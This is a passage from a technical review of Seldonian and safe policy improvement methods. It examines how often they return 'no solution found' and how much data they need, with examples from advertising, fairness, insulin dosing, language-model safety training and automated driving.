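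Work from 2025 and 2026 has saved more data by using extra knowledge, but the comparisons are still with similar methods. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* compares its pooled version of SPIBB only with standard SPIBB. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a "shield" to SPIBB and to a second method that penalises uncertain values. The shield removes actions that might lead to a state the user has marked as unsafe. To build it, the algorithm puts an interval around every transition probability and calculates the worst-case chance, within those intervals, of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. It keeps only the actions for which that chance is high enough.

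Across 1,000 runs per setting, the shielded and unshielded versions performed similarly on large logs, but the shielded ones reached that performance with less data. In a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. The gain depends on knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On small logs from a task of crossing a frozen lake, the shielded policies scored just above zero because they avoided the holes without reaching the goal, so they were safe but no more useful than a fallback.

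*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) comes closer to the original idea of "no solution found". Its algorithm changes the policy only at state-action pairs where confidence is high enough, and elsewhere it returns an explicit signal to defer, for example to a human expert. The paper reports better returns than SPIBB without access to the true baseline policy. A user can also count how often the algorithm defers, which SPIBB's returned policy doesn't show directly.

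*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers 114 datasets, with about 1,400 trained policies for each, and finds that the choice of settings can change which algorithm performs best as well as the scores. Tuning also affects the 2019 results, because Laroche and colleagues chose the competing methods' settings by their true performance in the simulator. A website owner with one log can't measure true performance this way, so the amount of data they would need to match a well-tuned learner could be quite different from what the curves suggest.

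### When more data doesn't help

In some problems, unlike those above, the curve doesn't rise towards the optimum however large the log is. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) studies environments in which the program sees only part of the state. For example, a voicemail system has to guess what a caller wants. A policy that randomizes its actions can do better than one that always responds to the same observation in the same way, because randomness makes up for some of the missing memory.

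When the new policy had no more memory than the old one, SPIBB and the unconstrained learner both converged to fixed choices that performed equally well, but worse than the baseline. Raising SPIBB's threshold didn't guarantee an improvement, while giving the new policy more memory made improvement reliable. With enough data, a test based on importance sampling would reject the worse policy, because it relies on the recorded actions and their probabilities, not on a model of the states.

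There is also a lower limit on the data that any certificate requires, however good the method. According to *The Certification Exponent* (2026), some improvements can be certified from a handful of trajectories and others not at all. The paper uses an inequality that links the average number of trajectories a method needs to the probability that it certifies a policy wrongly. Rearranged, it gives

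average number of trajectories ≥ ln(1/δ) / KL

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily one trajectory, on average, distinguishes the real environment from one in which the candidate is no better than the baseline. The limit has to hold for every such environment, so the one hardest to distinguish from the real environment determines it.

In the website example, suppose advertisement A has a click rate of 10% and B one of 30%, and the baseline shows A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%. The candidate swaps these shares. The hardest alternative to rule out is that both advertisements have a click rate of 14%. The KL divergence between the true click rates and this alternative is about 0.023 per session, so with δ at 0.05, any method that certifies the candidate needs at least 132 sessions on average. An importance-sampling t-test that treats the baseline's performance as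 known has a 50% chance of passing with about 170 test sessions, and an 80% chance with about 385. Even a perfect test couldn't greatly reduce the number of sessions needed in this one-page problem.

If the candidate relies on an advertisement that the baseline never shows, the log has the same distribution whether that advertisement is good or bad. The KL divergence between the two cases is then zero, so no number of sessions is enough to certify the change.

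## How often is "no solution found" reported in fairness, medical and language-model studies?

Seldonian algorithms apply the 2015 procedure, which searches on one part of the data and runs a single test on the rest, to any limit that a user can write as a formula. Studies of these algorithms usually plot the solution rate, the share of runs that return a solution, so they come closest to reporting the fallback rate directly. The best-known study, on fairness and insulin dosing, shows the solution rate as curves and gives almost no numbers in the text. The main language-model study gives the rate as a number for only one dataset size, where it is 100%.

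### A limit on harm differs from a bar on reward

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, express each limit as a function g that is above zero when a solution misbehaves. Given a dataset D, the algorithm a has to satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user can set several limits, each with its own δ. The 2015 method is the special case with a single limit, where g is the performance that a new policy would lose relative to the baseline. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* acknowledges that the 2015 method allowed no other kind of limit.

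A limit can contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with δ. If a hospital wants a program that misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, δ is the allowed chance that the algorithm returns a program that misses more.

The baseline always meets a requirement to earn at least as much reward as the baseline, but it may not meet a limit on unfairness. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues show this with simulated job applicants from two groups, whose aptitudes average +1 and −1. Each applicant's résumé score equals their aptitude plus random noise. The line that predicts aptitude most accurately multiplies the score by two thirds, so on average it underrates the first group by 0.33 and overrates the second by 0.33. More data would not remove this 0.67 gap between the groups' average errors.

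If the company already uses this line, wants a gap of at most 0.1, and keeps the line when the algorithm returns "no solution found", the gap stays nearly seven times the limit. The failure rate doesn't show this, because the framework defines "no solution found" as meeting every limit. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues intend the message mainly for cases with an existing way of making decisions to fall back on. They accept that the framework may not be viable where someone has to make a decision even when the algorithm finds no solution.

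Meeting the limit of 0.1 on the gap also raises the average squared error from 0.67 to 0.91, because the line has to multiply the score by at least 0.95.

Some fairness constraints cannot be satisfied together. The two groups' true average aptitudes differ by 2, so if their average predictions are equal, their average errors must differ by 2. No program can keep the gaps in average predictions and average errors both below 0.1, so a Seldonian algorithm should return "no solution found" with high probability even on a huge dataset. A solution rate that stays near zero may therefore come from contradictory constraints rather than a lack of data.

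### When no solution can pass

For some limits, the solution rate on small datasets is exactly zero. In the applicant example, the algorithm pairs applicants from the two groups and takes the difference between their prediction errors. It then tests whether the average difference is above −0.1 and whether it is below 0.1, with an error probability of δ/2 for each test.

Suppose the search finds a perfectly fair line, which predicts an aptitude equal to the score. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of 1.41. With δ = 0.05, the t-test adds a margin of about 1.96 × 1.41 / √pairs to the estimated gap. If four fifths of the data go to the test, this gives:

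| Applicants in the data | Test pairs | Margin | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.139 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 800 | 0.098 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 0.080 | 38% |
| 4,000 | 1,600 | 0.069 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.062 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.044 | 99% |

With 1,000 applicants, the margin is larger than the limit, so even an estimated gap of zero fails. A performance test can still be passed with little data, because the estimate can by chance be high enough to exceed any margin. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm couldn't accept anything until it had data on about 266,000 applicants, because the margin depends on the full range of possible values. Scores and aptitudes lie between −3 and 3, so the difference between two errors could be anywhere from −12 to 12.

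Unequal groups raise these numbers further, because the algorithm can form only as many pairs as the smaller group has members. If one group makes up 10% of applicants instead of half, the same number of pairs requires five times as much data.

The t-test usually errs towards caution with importance-weighted returns, but it errs towards accepting when the limit is on a rare harm. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, an exact test needs about 3,000 malignant cases without a single miss. The t-test can pass with far fewer. If the program misses none of 100 cases, the sample has no variation, so the margin is zero and the program passes. But a program that misses 1%, ten times the limit, has a 37% chance of catching all 100. A high solution rate on a small dataset may therefore be a warning sign.

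The candidate search also affects the solution rate. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues require a candidate to clear twice the margin that the t-test will apply, which makes up for the noisier training data. For a one-sided limit at δ = 0.05, this lowers the chance that a borderline candidate passes the search by luck from 21% under the 2015 method to about 5%. They warn that without the wider margin, the algorithm can frequently return "no solution found" when it could safely have returned a solution.

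### The three plots

The Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for running these algorithms, plots performance, solution rate and failure rate against the amount of data. The failure rate is the probability that the algorithm returns a solution that breaks the limit. The University of Massachusetts tutorial *Plotting* explains that finding a solution in a single run is encouraging but doesn't show how much data the algorithm needs to find one frequently.

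Readers can use the solution and failure rates together to work out what share of the returned solutions are bad, which they can't do from the 2015 error rates alone. The toolkit's performance curve is harder to interpret because it leaves out runs that end with "no solution found", whereas the 2015 experiments included every fallback in the average, at the baseline's performance. With a solution rate of 3% and 250 runs, a point on the toolkit's curve would be the average of seven or eight runs, which may have had unusually favourable data.

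By default, the toolkit uses ten dataset sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the original data, each about 2.15 times the previous one. In the applicant example, the solution rate rises from 3% to 99% between 2,000 and 10,000 applicants. A plot using the default sizes would have only two or three points in that range, too few to reliably read off the size at which half the runs find a solution.

For prediction tasks, the toolkit creates each run's dataset by drawing at random from the original data, with repeats. This is a practical way to get many datasets from one, but the results may look better than they would on new people. If a fifth of a full-sized dataset is used to search for a candidate, that fifth includes about 18% of the people in the original data. If the experimenter also uses the original data as the ground truth, a flexible model can score better because it has memorised some of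 those people.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grade point averages in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard algorithms (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) tended to overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. The Seldonian versions limited the difference between the average errors for men and women to 0.05 with roughly 95% confidence.

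This dataset was large enough for such a tight limit. If there are about as many men as women, the test has some 17,300 pairs. If the difference in error within a pair has a standard deviation of one grade point, the margin is about 0.015. Under the same assumptions, a dataset of fewer than about 3,800 students would have a margin above 0.05 and a solution rate of zero.

In a second experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0. The researchers imposed five definitions of fairness, one at a time, with δ = 0.05:

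| Definition | What has to be similar for men and women |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share with a positive prediction, compared as a ratio |
| Demographic parity | Share with a positive prediction, compared as a difference |
| Equal opportunity | Share of successful students whom the program wrongly rejects |
| Predictive equality | Share of unsuccessful students whom the program wrongly accepts |
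| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error |

Some fairness definitions use less of the data than others. Equal opportunity, for example, uses only students whose average was above 3.0. If they were 40% of the total, the test would need two and a half times as many students as one that used everyone to have the same number of relevant cases.

For each definition, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues plotted accuracy, solution rate and failure rate over 250 runs. They report that the Seldonian algorithms returned solutions with "a reasonable amount of data" and without significant losses of accuracy. The text doesn't give the solution rates at small, medium and large sample sizes, so they can only be read from the curves. With 250 runs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for a plotted rate of 50% and 1.4 for a rate of 5%.

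The comparison methods, which included ordinary classifiers and two fairness tools, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a solution. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each produced unfair results under at least one definition of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions, partly because they were allowed to return no solution.

### Insulin doses

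The same article has the clearest medical example. People with type 1 diabetes often use a bolus calculator, a formula for how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can cause hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar). The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes explains that a physician often personalises the calculator from the patient's records.

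Thomas, da Silva and colleagues treated the calculator's settings as a policy and each simulated day as a trajectory. They required that a new policy not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it was under the initial policy. The initial policy always meets this requirement, just as it meets a requirement that reward not fall, so keeping it is always allowed. That doesn't make it safe, because a patient whose current settings cause frequent low blood sugar would keep them until the test found settings that were at least as good.

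In 200 runs, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. This implies, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below 1.5%. The algorithm could safely improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The article plots the probability of changing the policy against the amount of data but doesn't give the values in the text.

One to five months is about 30 to 150 trajectories, far fewer than the thousands needed in advertising. If δ was 0.05 and four fifths of the days were used for the test, a 50% pass rate requires a gain of about 0.34 standard deviations with 30 days and 0.15 with 150. The initial settings probably left a lot of room for improvement, and a patient whose settings were already well adjusted might wait much longer for a change.

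The unconstrained learner in this experiment used importance sampling to find the policy that looked best. It often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its reward function penalised this. A few lucky days in the data can make a dangerous policy look good despite the penalty.

The article also plots two averages for the Seldonian algorithm, one over all runs and one over only the runs in which the policy changed. The initial policy's expected return is −0.1116, so the solution rate at any dataset size is the first average's gain over −0.1116 divided by the second's. The 2015 plots of mean performance lack the second average, so they give only bounds on the solution rate.

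Neither algorithm was meant for clinical use. All the data came from a simulator of human metabolism, and a real patient's habits and needs would also change over the five months.

### Offline bandits and changing environments

RobinHood (Metevier et al., 2019) applies the same procedure to contextual bandits, in which each trajectory has a single decision, such as whether a bank approves a loan. Users can write their own definition of fairness, and the algorithm returns a policy only if it passes the test for that definition.

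This is harder than the grade prediction task because the log contains outcomes only for the decisions the old policy made. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, whereas every student's actual grade is known. The algorithm therefore has to reweight the recorded outcomes, which makes the estimate for each group noisier and lowers the solution rate.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's search method and high-probability guarantee make it hard to scale to large datasets with many variables, and that it might force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. The scaling problem involves computing time as much as data, since a slow search on a large dataset may find only poor candidates, which then fail the test.

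In 2020, Chandak and colleagues extended safe policy improvement to environments that change over time. Their method estimates how a candidate policy would have performed at each point in the past and forecasts its future performance from the trend. Forecasting makes fallback to the baseline more likely. With a linear trend over the log, a forecast for the next trajectory has about four times the variance of a simple average, so reaching the same pass rate takes about four times as much data. With a quadratic trend, it takes about nine times as much.

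In the earlier website example, a gain of 0.1 with σ = 1 needed a log of about 775 trajectories for an 80% pass rate. With a straight-line forecast, it would need about 3,100. Using the simple average instead would ignore the trend, so the test could accept a candidate whose advantage had already disappeared.

### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. People compare pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The algorithm then trains the language model to write answers with high reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Finally, it runs a t-test on the trained model's average cost, using prompts it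 has set aside.

In 30 runs with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training samples each, every candidate passed the test (a solution rate of 100%) and none broke the limit on a large held-out dataset. With 95% confidence, the method returns a solution in at least 90% of such runs and breaks the limit in less than 10%, which is just enough to confirm the guarantee. The researchers used the smallest of their three models, with 1.5 billion parameters, because each run requires training the model again. The main results give no solution rates at other sample sizes, so they don't show where the rate begins to fall.

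The test was so easy to pass partly because it doesn't need importance sampling, whose large weights can make estimates noisy. The cost model can score any answer, so the algorithm has the candidate write new answers and scores those. The training is also deliberately pessimistic. The algorithm adds two margins to the average cost, one based on the number of samples in each training step and multiplied by 4, the other based on the size of the test set and multiplied by 2. The candidates therefore tend to be well within the limit.

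The limit also seems to have been loose. In a second experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on the average cost. Their method met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar limit but no final test, met the first three. If a model can reach an average cost of −12, very few candidates will fail a limit of 0. Each limit had only one run, so the experiment doesn't measure how often either method fails.

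The second experiment also reserved a much smaller share of its data for the test than the 2015 method did, with 4,000 test samples and 72,000 training samples. At δ = 0.1, a test of 4,000 prompts adds a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. When every test sample is a fresh answer from the candidate, a few thousand are enough, and most of the data can go to training.

The guarantee depends on what the cost model measures. Chittepu and colleagues train it only on which of two answers is more harmful, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out. A cost of zero therefore doesn't necessarily separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and a solution rate measured against that limit is weak evidence of how harmful the answers are.

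The limit also applies to the average cost. A model that gives 97 answers with a cost of −10 and 3 with a cost of +100 has an average cost of −6.7, which is within a limit of 0. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model classified between 97% and 99% of the new method's answers as safe.

The test didn't seem to reduce helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from the two methods on 100 new prompts. For helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred their method's answer in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29. Safe RLHF is also constrained, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limit itself reduces helpfulness.

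If the algorithm returned "no solution found", the user could go back to the model from before this stage of training. That model had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and it might not meet the limit either. In the same evaluation, GPT-4 judged the new method's answer less harmful than the earlier model's on 85 of 100 prompts. A company could keep a considerably more harmful model because the new one narrowly failed a test.

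Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes that prompts after deployment resemble those in the data. Users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection would break this assumption, and we couldn't tell from the solution rate, because the test uses only prompts from the data.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses another limitation. A Seldonian algorithm can certify the solutions it returns but can't regulate an existing one that someone else's algorithm trained. This matters for language models because many companies use a model from another developer. They could run the safety test on it, but if it failed, the framework would offer no way to adjust the model so that it passed.

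### Automated driving

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, from December 2024, again sets a minimum reward, but applies it in each round of training. In each round, a simulated car drives 39 trajectories with the current policy. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trains a candidate policy on a third of them, and the other two thirds are used to test it with a BCa bootstrap bound. If the candidate fails, the planner keeps the current policy and adds another 39 trajectories to the data.

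Jia Hu and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed, so the fallback rate is unknown. They compared confidence levels of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and found that higher confidence led to fewer policy changes and steadier improvement. This agrees with the pass-rate formula. Under the normal approximation, a candidate needs about six times as much data for a 50% chance of passing at 0.90 as at 0.70.

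The final policy's return was higher than that of PPO without the test, by 44.7% when a truck suddenly cut in and by 108.2% when the car in front braked hard. Ordinary PPO's performance fluctuated during training, and the test seems to have filtered out many of the bad updates. As with Daedalus, the guarantee applies to each round, not to the whole run.

The way the planner scales returns could also let bad candidates through. Thomas and colleagues scaled returns between 0 and 1 in 2015, while Hu and colleagues scale them between −1 and 1. If a candidate is very different from the current policy, most importance weights are close to zero, and so is the estimated performance. On the 0-to-1 scale, zero is the lowest possible return, so the candidate fails. On the −1-to-1 scale, if the current policy averages −0.3, an estimate near zero looks like an improvement, and the candidate can pass even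 if it would crash every time. This can happen only while the current policy's scaled return is negative, which is most likely early in training.

The planner has a second fallback for this period, a rule-based driver that takes over whenever the learned policy's return is lower than the rule-based driver's. This driver was a reasonable default in congested motorway traffic, where it avoided collisions more often than PPO did. But it would have been dangerous in the two emergencies, where it succeeded in only about 27% of tests with the truck and in none with the braking car. The final learned policy had no collisions in either emergency.
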